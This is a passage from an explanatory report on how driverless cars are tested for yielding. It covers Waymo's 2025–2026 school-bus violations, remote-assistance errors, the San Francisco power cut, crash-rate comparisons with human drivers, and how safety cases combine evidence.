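Some of the failures were in easy cases. In one 2025 run, the researchers classed the situation as low-risk because a person began to cross 14.7 metres ahead. Autoware didn't brake until it was very close to the person, and then never braked harder than 2.5 metres per second squared. A test of only the hardest cases might not have shown how basic this weakness was.

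A car can also wait too long and still pass the examination. Autoware hit nobody at the crosswalk, but the 2026 paper reports that in 71% of runs it stayed still for several seconds after the person was out of the way. In six of the 150 runs, it moved into the space less than a second after the person had left it. The 2025 version recorded distances and reaction times, while the 2026 version also classes each run on a scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The scale shows when a car yields unnecessarily, but unnecessary yielding still doesn't affect whether the car passes.

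The researchers also tried the examination on a real Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could drive over without damage. The Tesla faced five cases of a car turning left across its path and five of a child crossing away from a crosswalk, at about 20 miles per hour, and passed all ten. Even if the cases had been independent and chosen at random, a car that failed one encounter in four would have a 5.6% chance of passing them all. Liu and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration that the method works with real cars, not that the Tesla is safe.

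With a fixed list, anyone can repeat the test and compare two cars on the same cases. But once developers know the list, they can train for it. The randomised laps are harder to prepare for, which is one reason to use both parts.

### Ordinary cases and cases nobody thought of

Liu and colleagues argue against concentrating only on unusual events. They cite research in which more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to include ordinary situations in a test, but it doesn't show that unusual ones are safe. If, for example, 99% of driving is ordinary and accounts for 90% of crashes, the crash rate per mile is 11 times higher in unusual situations.

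A set of tests can also seem to cover more than it does. The 14 situations in the 2026 examination include the main types of collision between vehicles, and collisions with pedestrians. According to the researchers, these types account for 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. But one type of collision can have many causes. A car may hit another at an angle because it misjudged a gap, lost track of who arrived first, or thought that a driver's wave was meant for it. The examination tests whether the car can judge a gap, but it includes no four-way stops or waving drivers. It tests whether the car obeys traffic law only at traffic lights.

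Critical configurations have the same problem. The calculation uses only distances, speeds and the car's ability to brake and accelerate, so it can't produce a case that is difficult because of a gesture. A tester could add the gesture, but would first have to think of it and then decide how the car should respond.

The randomised laps are better at finding unexpected combinations. The researchers had not planned the situation that revealed the roundabout fault, which arose because many simulated cars were moving at once. But randomised laps can only produce behaviour that the simulated drivers are capable of. If those drivers never wave, waving has a probability of zero in the simulator, and no weight can correct for that. To include it, the researchers would need to know how often drivers wave at four-way stops, whom they wave to, and what they do if the other car doesn't move. A fleet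 could collect this data on the road, but only after its developers had noticed that waving was missing from the simulator.

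## Software updates and the school-bus failures

Every test described so far measures one version of the driving software. Companies keep replacing that version, often to fix failures found in testing. Testers then have to work out how much of the earlier evidence still applies. After Waymo released an update in August 2025, some of its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing.

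### Why an update can undo a test result

In conventional software, an engineer who changes one part can often trace which other parts depend on it and retest only those. Correcting the formula for braking distance doesn't change the code that reads speed-limit signs. In a neural network, the same parameters help produce the responses to cyclists, buses and junctions, so training the network on new examples of one can alter how it responds to the others. When Luo and colleagues trained two driving models to obey stop signs, the models became slightly worse at avoiding pedestrians.

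A new component can also change the behaviour of old ones that use its output. Suppose a planner moves the car out of the way whenever the prediction software estimates at least a 50% chance that the car is blocking a bus. When a school bus stops to pick up children, the old prediction software estimates a 20% chance, so the car waits. The new software estimates 60%, so the car drives off, even though the planner hasn't changed.

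Testing the prediction software by itself may not reveal the problem. Suppose the old version makes 4,000 errors in 100,000 predictions and the new one makes 2,000. If errors about stopped school buses rise from 1 to 60 in the same test, the overall error rate still falls by half.

Such changes are harder to find in an end-to-end model. In a system with separate stages, engineers can record a value such as "must yield to this bus", run both versions on the same recordings, and list every encounter in which the value differs. A pure end-to-end model has no such value. Engineers can compare the two versions' planned paths, but a plan to stay still for five seconds looks the same whether the car would wait for the bus's lights to go off or only for a gap in the traffic. They can also train a second model to estimate, from the network's internal numbers, whether it is treating the bus as something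 to yield to. The second model may be wrong, and it may stop working after an update changes those numbers.

### Which evidence carries over

Tests of parts that the update doesn't change, such as the brakes and cameras, still apply if the new software uses those parts in the same way. Recordings also remain useful, because engineers can run the new version on them.

For yielding, old test results apply to a new software version only where it would behave the same way as the old one. Suppose a fleet has recorded 3,000 encounters with stopped school buses, and the old version handled them all correctly. When engineers run the new version on the recordings, it makes the same plans as the old one throughout 2,940 encounters and a different plan at some point in the other 60. In the 2,940, the car would have followed its recorded path, so nobody around it would have had a reason to act differently,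 and the old results still apply. Engineers have to run the other 60 in closed-loop simulation or on a test track. If the new version handles those correctly, it has 3,000 encounters without a failure, which by the rule of three puts its failure rate below about one in 1,000.

This assumes that future encounters will resemble the recorded ones, and that the developers didn't train the new version on these recordings or choose it because it did well on them. Otherwise the new version may do worse on the next 3,000 buses than it did on these.

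If nobody reruns the old encounters, the old mileage supports the new version only on the assumption that the update made nothing worse, and the mileage can't justify that assumption. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that an update has broken the car's behaviour around school buses. A broken version would fail at one bus in 200, and an unbroken one would never fail. However many buses the old version handled, the chance stays at 10% until the new version starts to meet buses itself. After *n* clean encounters it is

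0.1 × 0.995ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.995ⁿ + 0.9)

which falls to 1% after about 480 encounters. The next update may put the tester back at 10%.

### The August 2025 release

A stopped school bus is a simpler yielding situation than a four-way stop because nobody has to work out who arrived first. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), every American state requires traffic in both directions to stop when a school bus stops for children on a two-lane road without a median. The car waits until the bus's red lights stop flashing and its stop arm, the swing-out stop sign on its side, folds away. States have different rules for wider roads, but most cases have a clear right answer.

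*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025, gives the company's account of the failures. Waymo's driving system has features that keep a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features were present before August, apparently without causing this problem. The release of 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path instead of continuing to yield.

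In the first known event, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected this, and engineers later linked it to the new release.

A Waymo car also passed a school bus in Atlanta that day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and along its left side. It passed near children who were getting off. Waymo's explanation at the time differed from the one in the recall report. The company said the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to a statement in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* It isn't clear whether this was also the "first known event",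 since the car slowed to 5 miles per hour according to the recall report but stopped according to NHTSA.

NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, so the regulator thought similar events had probably occurred. At that rate, the fleet would have driven about 15 million miles between mid-September and early November. Waymo had passed 100 million miles in July, all on earlier software.

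### The fix and the recall

In October, Waymo's engineers found the fault that was making its cars pass stopped school buses more often. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update, and Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. The new software prioritises staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way.

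The Austin Independent School District in Texas had been gathering its own evidence from cameras on its buses. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), the district said that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. One car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place.

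The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But the last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix. Some or all of the five cars may therefore still have had the old software. Finding out would require knowing which version each car was running, which NHTSA asked for on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

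The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, Topka, NHTSA's director of defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to stop service. On 5 December, Axios reported that the company had agreed to a recall (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

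Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. All of them had received the fix by 17 November, so the recall brought no new software. By then the problem extended beyond Austin. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May, the latest on 11 November.

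In early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo tested two cars there for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, later told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns and conditions, as Medill on the Hill's *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate* (2026) reports.

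Such data can help a car recognise that a bus's signals are on. They are less useful for finding out when the software will calculate that a car is in the way, because that may depend on surrounding traffic, which a car park lacks. Four hours is also too short to establish a low failure rate. If each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the two would have made 240 approaches, and even if none had failed, that would only put the failure rate below about one in 80. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that "another two or three violations" followed the session. Blad describes one on 19 December, when a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross the street to a waiting bus.

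### A wrong answer from remote assistance

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a person gave the car the wrong information. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary report on the event from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.

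Shortly before 8 a.m., the bus had stopped on a five-lane road with no median. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The Waymo car, coming the other way with nobody inside, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

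Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. Four passed before the agent answered, three travelling in the same direction as the bus and one in the lane beside the Waymo car. Other drivers' behaviour can be useful evidence when an automated car is unsure about a signal, but here it would have misled the car.

The recall report described a fault that made cars drive on because the software calculated that they were in the way. In January the car waited and asked for help, so correcting that fault would not have prevented this violation. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no reason for the agent's mistake. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

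A tester who examines only the software in the car will miss failures like this. NHTSA's information request covers any system "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the automated driving. Suppose the software asks for help at one stopped bus in 20, and agents wrongly answer "No" to one question in 100. The car then illegally passes one bus in 2,000, even if the software makes no mistakes. Testers need to measure the agents' error rate too, with video and time pressure like those of real calls. Testers would need about 3,000 answers without an error to show that agents answer fewer than one question in 1,000 wrongly.

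Asking two agents would cut an error rate of one in 100 to one in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but two people watching the same unclear video may well make the same mistake. The software could also require more evidence before acting on a "No" than on a "Yes", because a wrong "No" may send the car past children crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" usually makes it wait until the bus leaves. For example, after a "No", the car could wait until its own cameras also showed that the stop arm had folded away. It would then sometimes yield unnecessarily, such as when a driver had left the stop arm out by mistake.

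### Counting the violations

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, and it may last 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has solved the problem. The regulator said that most of the incidents identified in its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix.

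The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and that it had received no citations since March 2026.

Published counts of the violations differ, mostly because they cover different cities and dates:

| Source | Count | What it covers |
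|---|---|---|
| Austin ISD, 20 November 2025 | 19 | Austin, since the start of the school year |
| CBS News, December 2025 | 20 | Austin, since the start of the school year |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, December 2025 | 6 | Atlanta, since May |
| NHTSA's recall report, 10 December 2025 | 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the fault, from 25 September to 14 November |
| School Transportation News, January 2026 | 24 | Austin, up to mid-January |
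| Blad, 29 January 2026 | 23 and 9 | Austin this school year, and Atlanta since May 2025 |

Blad gives 23 violations for Austin, although School Transportation News had already reported 24, so the dates don't explain the difference. Some later articles also repeat old numbers. The Straits Times' report from November 2026 still gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, the totals from a year earlier.

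NHTSA's statement implies many more incidents than the school districts had reported by January. The first 19 violations in Austin and the first six in Atlanta all happened before 17 November 2025. If NHTSA's total includes those 25, at least 26 more must have happened after that date to make up the majority. The districts' later counts add only about five in Austin and three in Atlanta. The rest could have happened in other cities or later in 2026, or come from Waymo's own records, since NHTSA had asked for every incident the company knew about, including those without a citation. The notice gives neither the total nor the dates.

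### Known causes and open questions

Two causes have reasonably good support. One is the August release, although that is Waymo's own account and the NTSB has not yet published findings on the cause. The other is the agent's wrong answer in January, which the NTSB has documented for that one event.

The software release probably doesn't explain all the violations. Atlanta's schools count their cases from May 2025, three months before the release. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing stopped buses, which implies that the cars had sometimes passed them before. The company linked only 12 citations to the fault, fewer than half of the 25 violations the two districts had counted by mid-November.

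The recall report describes cars that had stopped, or were stopping, and then went on. But videos obtained by a Texas television station showed some cars not stopping at all, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, adds that many of the cars did not visibly slow down. The published evidence doesn't establish whether these cars failed to detect the bus's signals or detected them and didn't respond.

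Nobody has established why violations continued after the fix. The fix may have only partly corrected the original fault, or the later cases may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did. The November update and the recall were the same fix, though Koopman counts them as two failed attempts to solve the problem. The November update may still have been Waymo's second attempt, because the company told ConsumerAffairs in October that it had already made improvements for school buses.

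Koopman also suspects that end-to-end learning played a part. He expects it to do well in ordinary driving but to make unusual rules hard to correct, such as the rule that a stop sign on a school bus means something different from one on a post. He presents this as a possibility that investigators have yet to confirm. Waymo's explanation suggests that its engineers could trace the fault to a specific calculation that the car was in the way. That would be difficult in a pure end-to-end model.

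In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, Waymo had either missed it or failed to act on it. If it was new, Waymo's pre-release checks had not caught it, and the earlier miles had not predicted how the new software would treat school buses. The evidence so far suggests some of each, with occasional failures before August and more afterwards.

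### Waymo's defence and its critics

Waymo points out that none of these violations led to a collision, and it wrote in the recall report that the cars' sensors could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This is a reason to think the danger was lower than with a distracted human driver. But 24 violations without a collision are weak evidence, because by the rule of three the chance of a collision per violation could still be as high as about one in eight. Koopman replies that a human driver couldn't excuse an illegal pass by saying nobody was hurt.

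Peña also told CBS News that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that he was confident they did so better than human drivers. Waymo often adds that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That figure covers driving in general, so it could be true even if the cars were worse than people at stopping for buses.

Blad cites a survey-based estimate that human drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year in the United States. But comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require dividing each group's violations by its encounters with stopped buses. Waymo's safety board considered the human rate before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't give it.

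Koopman instead made a rough comparison per vehicle. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars. The district had cited more than 7,000 violations by all drivers in an area of about 700,000 people, which he puts at roughly one per 100 human drivers. He concludes that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a taxi spends much more of the day on the road than a private car. NHTSA's figures of 2 million miles a week and about 2,000 cars work out at about 1,000 miles per car each week. If a private car covers 250 miles a week, a Waymo car drives about four times as far, and the gap shrinks from about twelve times to about three. The smaller figure is also uncertain, because Waymo's cars may meet more or fewer buses per mile than other cars.

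The district also reported that about 98% of the drivers it cited during the first half of the school year did not receive a second citation. Koopman takes this as a sign that people learn faster than Waymo's cars. But this comparison counts some 200 cars as one driver, though together they meet more buses than one person could. A fairer comparison is that a citation may change how one person drives the next day, while Waymo's cars change only when the company updates their software, and then they all change together.

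Koopman holds that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human in each situation. A reader of his second article asked whether far fewer deaths overall might justify worse driving in a few rare situations. Waymo may not have had to make that trade-off. Koopman suggested that it treat stopped school buses as outside the operational design domain until it fixed the problem, and avoid them by using their published routes and stop times. This would have lost Waymo some business, and passengers who took other cars would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

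### How long it takes to tell whether a fix worked

Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week gives a starting point. If violations happened independently at that rate, the chance of none in *t* school weeks would be

e^(−1.5*t*)

which is about 5% after two weeks. Two clean weeks would therefore have been fairly good evidence that the fix had helped. It takes much longer to show that it had helped enough. By the rule of three, *t* clean weeks put the rate below about 3/*t* a week. To show a fall of at least 90%, to 0.15 violations a week, takes 20 clean school weeks. To show a fall of 99% takes 200, or more than five school years.

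Calculating a failure rate from these counts requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. If, purely for illustration, Waymo's cars in Austin had met 300 a week and the bus cameras had caught every violation, the cars would have been failing at one bus in 200. If the district would accept one failure in 10,000, the cars would need 30,000 encounters without a failure to show that they met that standard. That would take 100 school weeks at 300 buses a week, or 20 weeks at 1,500.

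Pooling encounters from every city is faster, taking ten weeks to reach 30,000 at an assumed 3,000 a week. But many of those buses may not have cameras, in which case the tester has to rely largely on recordings from Waymo's cars. People would have to check those recordings, because software that fails to detect a bus's signals won't flag its own violation.

The violations continued after the November update. CBS News counted at least four by late January, and the district's totals of 19 and 24 suggest about five by mid-January. If schools were closed for three of the eight weeks after 17 November, the old rate would have produced seven or eight violations on average. Even if the update had changed nothing, there would have been a 13% chance of four or fewer violations and a 24% chance of five or fewer. The Austin counts therefore neither confirm nor rule out the "material improvement" that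 Waymo claimed in January. The company could have had better evidence from its other cities.

Waymo's statement about citations is more encouraging. Even if the last citation came at the end of March 2026, about 20 school weeks had passed without another by early November. If Austin's cameras were still catching every violation and the cars were meeting as many buses as before, the rate there had probably fallen by at least 90%. But those weeks probably span several software releases, so we can pool them only if we assume that none of those releases changed how the cars behave around school buses.

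## What crash records and safety cases can establish

When critics raised the school-bus violations, Waymo responded partly by citing its crash record. That record now covers enough driving to support firm conclusions about how often its cars crash, including at junctions. It provides much less evidence about whether they yield correctly in situations they rarely encounter.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

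By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of who was at fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 94% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 50. If the expected number is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%.

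Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's federal Standing General Order. For human drivers, it divides the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, excluding motorways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

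The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 13 such crashes with an injury, while human drivers would have had about 340. An earlier peer-reviewed study found almost the same reduction over 56.7 million miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They removed those that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a human driving, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining case to the police. Only 22% met this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes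 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

These are the three sets of results for junctions. The intervals for Waymo's latest figures treat the expected number of human crashes as exact.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Between vehicles at a junction, with an injury | 96% (87% to 99%) |
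| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Between vehicles at a junction, with an airbag deployed | 91% (76% to 98%) |
| Waymo | 220.6 million | Between vehicles at a junction, with an injury | 96% (93% to 98%) |
| Waymo | 220.6 million | Between vehicles at a junction, with an airbag deployed | 95% (90% to 97%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Side-on or angled, serious enough to report to the police | 61% (41% to 74%) |

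The IIHS reduction is smaller partly because it includes milder crashes and uses a different human benchmark. It still shows that Waymo's cars have fewer side-on and angled crashes than human drivers do.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crashes instead of the crash rate, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, usually because of a failure to yield, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human crashes. The driverless share was between 23% and 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report.

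A language model sorted the crashes into types from the companies' descriptions, and Jang had no independent record to check how well it identified turns across someone's path. Even when Jang counted every crash involving a left turn or U-turn as this type, it usually made up a smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was larger, however, when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match driverless cars' operating conditions. The result is therefore suggestive, and because it concerns only the mix of crash types, it can't show that these crashes are rare per mile.

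Jang also found that when two vehicles on crossing paths collided, the automated one was stationary in 20% of cases, compared with 0.4% for human-driven vehicles. Some of the automated vehicles may have braked in time and been hit anyway. Others may have yielded unnecessarily by stopping in the junction. The crash type alone doesn't show which happened.

### Criticisms of the comparison

Waymo's researchers led the 2025 study, and the company has a stake in the result. Waymo replies that the methods went through peer review and that anyone can repeat the analysis, because it publishes the identification number of every crash report it used. A company that left crashes out would also risk action by NHTSA.

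The IIHS study is better evidence on this point, though only partly independent of Waymo. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo's published mileage, because nobody else has it, and on crash descriptions written by the companies. Those descriptions can mislead. In 26 of Jang's crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model's classification based on the company's description matched in only seven. Teoh and colleagues judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 6 of 45 side-on and angled crashes across all companies, but they had to rely on the same kind of description.

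The choice of benchmark has a larger effect on the numbers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, nearly six times the 1.27 used in the IIHS study. Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the busy districts its cars serve. The IIHS study makes neither adjustment and covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's benchmark probably better reflects the streets its cars use.

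The main conclusion still holds. Raising the IIHS rate to allow for unreported crashes gives about 1.87 per million miles, and Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.70 would still be 63% lower. Without Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes across all five cities would be about 73% instead of 82%.

Some of the remaining difference may have nothing to do with driving skill. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang calculated that this explains about 42% of the gap in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Crash rates also vary with the time of day, and Waymo's benchmark doesn't adjust for that because the human mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. This limits where the result applies, but it doesn't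 make the comparison unfair if the human drivers were on similar roads.

Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo says it wants to measure how its cars change current road safety, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, but point out that having fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't by itself make a car safe.

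Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for firm conclusions about deaths. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles studied and have a 33% chance of none, which was Waymo's result. Over 220.6 million miles, it would average about five and still have a 14% chance of two or fewer. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 275 million miles assumed no deaths. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives it more cases, and it shows a large reduction. It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths as well, but the data on fatal crashes can't yet confirm this.

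### Rare situations in a crash record

Suppose that a car comes to a four-way stop every mile, and that one failure to yield in 1,000 injures someone. Over 220.6 million miles, a fleet that failed to yield at one four-way stop in 1,000 would cause about 220 injury crashes there. Waymo's cars had only about 156 injury crashes of all kinds over that distance. On these assumptions, they fail to yield at no more than about one four-way stop in 1,400, and the true rate must be much lower, because most of the 156 crashes had other causes.

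If a car meets a police officer directing traffic by hand once every 10,000 miles, the same fleet has about 22,000 of these encounters. If it fails in one out of ten, it makes about 2,200 mistakes, but these cause only two injury crashes. Without those two crashes, the total would be 154 instead of 156. Chance alone could easily change a total of that size by a dozen in either direction, so a 10% failure rate in this situation would be invisible in the overall record.

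Sorting crashes by type helps only a little, because one type can have many causes. The 13 junction crashes could include a car that misread an officer's signal, but an analyst would have to read every description to find out.

These figures exclude mistakes that end without contact. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses dozens of times, which added nothing to the company's injury rate because nobody was hit. The figures also omit cases where a pedestrian steps back to let a car through, or where the car waits at a stop line until the driver behind gives up and overtakes.

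Rear-end crashes might reveal some unnecessary yielding, since a car that stops without reason is more likely to be hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did with human-driven vehicles, with a 95% interval from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase. These results show no sign that needless stopping causes many crashes. But they are weak evidence that Waymo's cars rarely wait too long at stop lines, because a car waiting there is already stationary and drivers usually see it in time.

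*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that calculate crashes per mile above simple lists of incidents. It adds that more data improve an evaluation only if they reduce uncertainty about the specific claim being tested. Another 200 million miles of ordinary driving would narrow the intervals in the table, but would add little evidence about how the car responds to the officer unless someone recorded those encounters and checked what the car did in each.

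### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many of its traffic lights out of action. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company's cars responded. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a person a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice, and so many cars did this at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for replies added to the congestion in streets that were already full.

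The city asked residents to stay at home so that emergency crews could get through. Waymo then suspended its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could handle an ordinary dark signal. Waymo counted the signals its cars had crossed successfully but didn't publish the number at which they got stuck, so the crossings don't give a failure rate. They also all took place in one city on one day, so they aren't 7,000 independent trials.

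Waymo says that asking for confirmation had worked in smaller power cuts. The same procedure can fail when more cars need it. Suppose 20 people answer questions from the cars, and each question takes one person 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars normally send five a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut raises this to 50, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 questions are unanswered, and a car that asks another must wait 15 minutes. The delay may lead to even more questions, since stationary cars block junctions and create more situations where other cars need help.

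Testing each encounter separately would never reveal this problem, because the failure that day was in the pool of agents that all the cars shared. With an agent ready to answer, a car would stop at the dark signal, send its question, get the right answer within a minute and go. It could do so thousands of times without a failure.

Independence matters for the rule of three, and it also affects how many cars get stuck at once. Suppose 100 cars are each stuck 1% of the time. If they get stuck independently, the chance that ten or more are stuck at a given moment is less than one in five million. But if they all depend on the same pool of agents, a shortage of agents can stop many cars together, even if each is still stuck only 1% of the time in the long run. Ten stuck cars can also do far more than ten times the harm of one, because traffic can get around a single car but may be blocked by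 a row of them.

To test for this, engineers could simulate a whole district without traffic lights, with hundreds of cars running at once and only as many agents as are actually on duty. They would have to measure how long cars wait and how many block the road, as well as how often cars cross safely. The same test would be useful for other events that affect many cars at once, such as a flood, a parade or a mobile network failure.

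As a remedy, Waymo planned to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. That should shorten the backlog, but a person would also check fewer of the cars' decisions, so more of them would have to be good enough without review. Engineers would need to test both effects.

### How a safety case combines evidence

A safety case brings together the evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the whole system, such as "this fleet can carry passengers in San Francisco without unreasonable risk", and breaks it into smaller claims that engineers can support with evidence. It must also explain why the evidence supports the claims.

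For dark signals, the smaller claims might be that the car:

- detects that the lights are off, including at night
- works out whose turn it is
- stays somewhere safe when it is unsure
- gets help quickly enough, even when many other cars need it

If Waymo's safety case had included the last of these claims in this form, somebody would have had to calculate how many questions the agents could answer. Writing the claim down gives a reviewer something definite to challenge, though the claim may still be false.

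Tests on the road, on a track and in simulation support different parts of a safety case. Road driving shows how often traffic signals go dark and how people behave when they do. In simulation, engineers can vary the timing and the number of road users thousands of times. On a track, they can put a real car among people or dummies and check whether the result matches the simulation.

Suppose road data show that a car meets a dark traffic signal once every 5,000 miles. In 20,000 simulated encounters, it fails ten times, or once in 2,000. When engineers repeat some of the simulated cases on a track, the car fails twice as often as the simulator predicted. They might then double the estimated failure rate to one in 1,000 encounters, or one failure every 5 million miles.

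The doubling is the weakest step because it rests on few track tests. A company can simulate 20,000 cases overnight but may manage only a few hundred on a track. If those produce four failures where the simulator predicted two, the true correction could be much smaller or larger than double. The correction also applies only to cases similar to the ones on the track. In a careful safety case, the company would give a range for the final figure and explain how the worse end would affect its safety claim.

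Small doubts also add up. If the overall claim depends on five smaller ones and the assessor has 95% confidence in each, confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75% in the worst case. It helps if one claim can be false without leading directly to harm. For example, if the car misjudges whose turn it is, a separate system may still brake for a cyclist. But that system provides less protection if both rely on the same camera and the cyclist is hidden from it.

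Developers usually write their own safety cases, so they can overlook a hazard or choose the evidence that suits them. An independent reviewer can help by looking for reasons a claim might be false. But the reviewer has to understand the system well, which is harder when the system is learned.

Companies also commonly limit the harm from a mistaken safety case by putting a few vehicles on the road, then adding more if nothing calls the safety claim into question, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes. This works well for faults that appear in any single car, but some faults appear only once the fleet is large, as the power cut showed.

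### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

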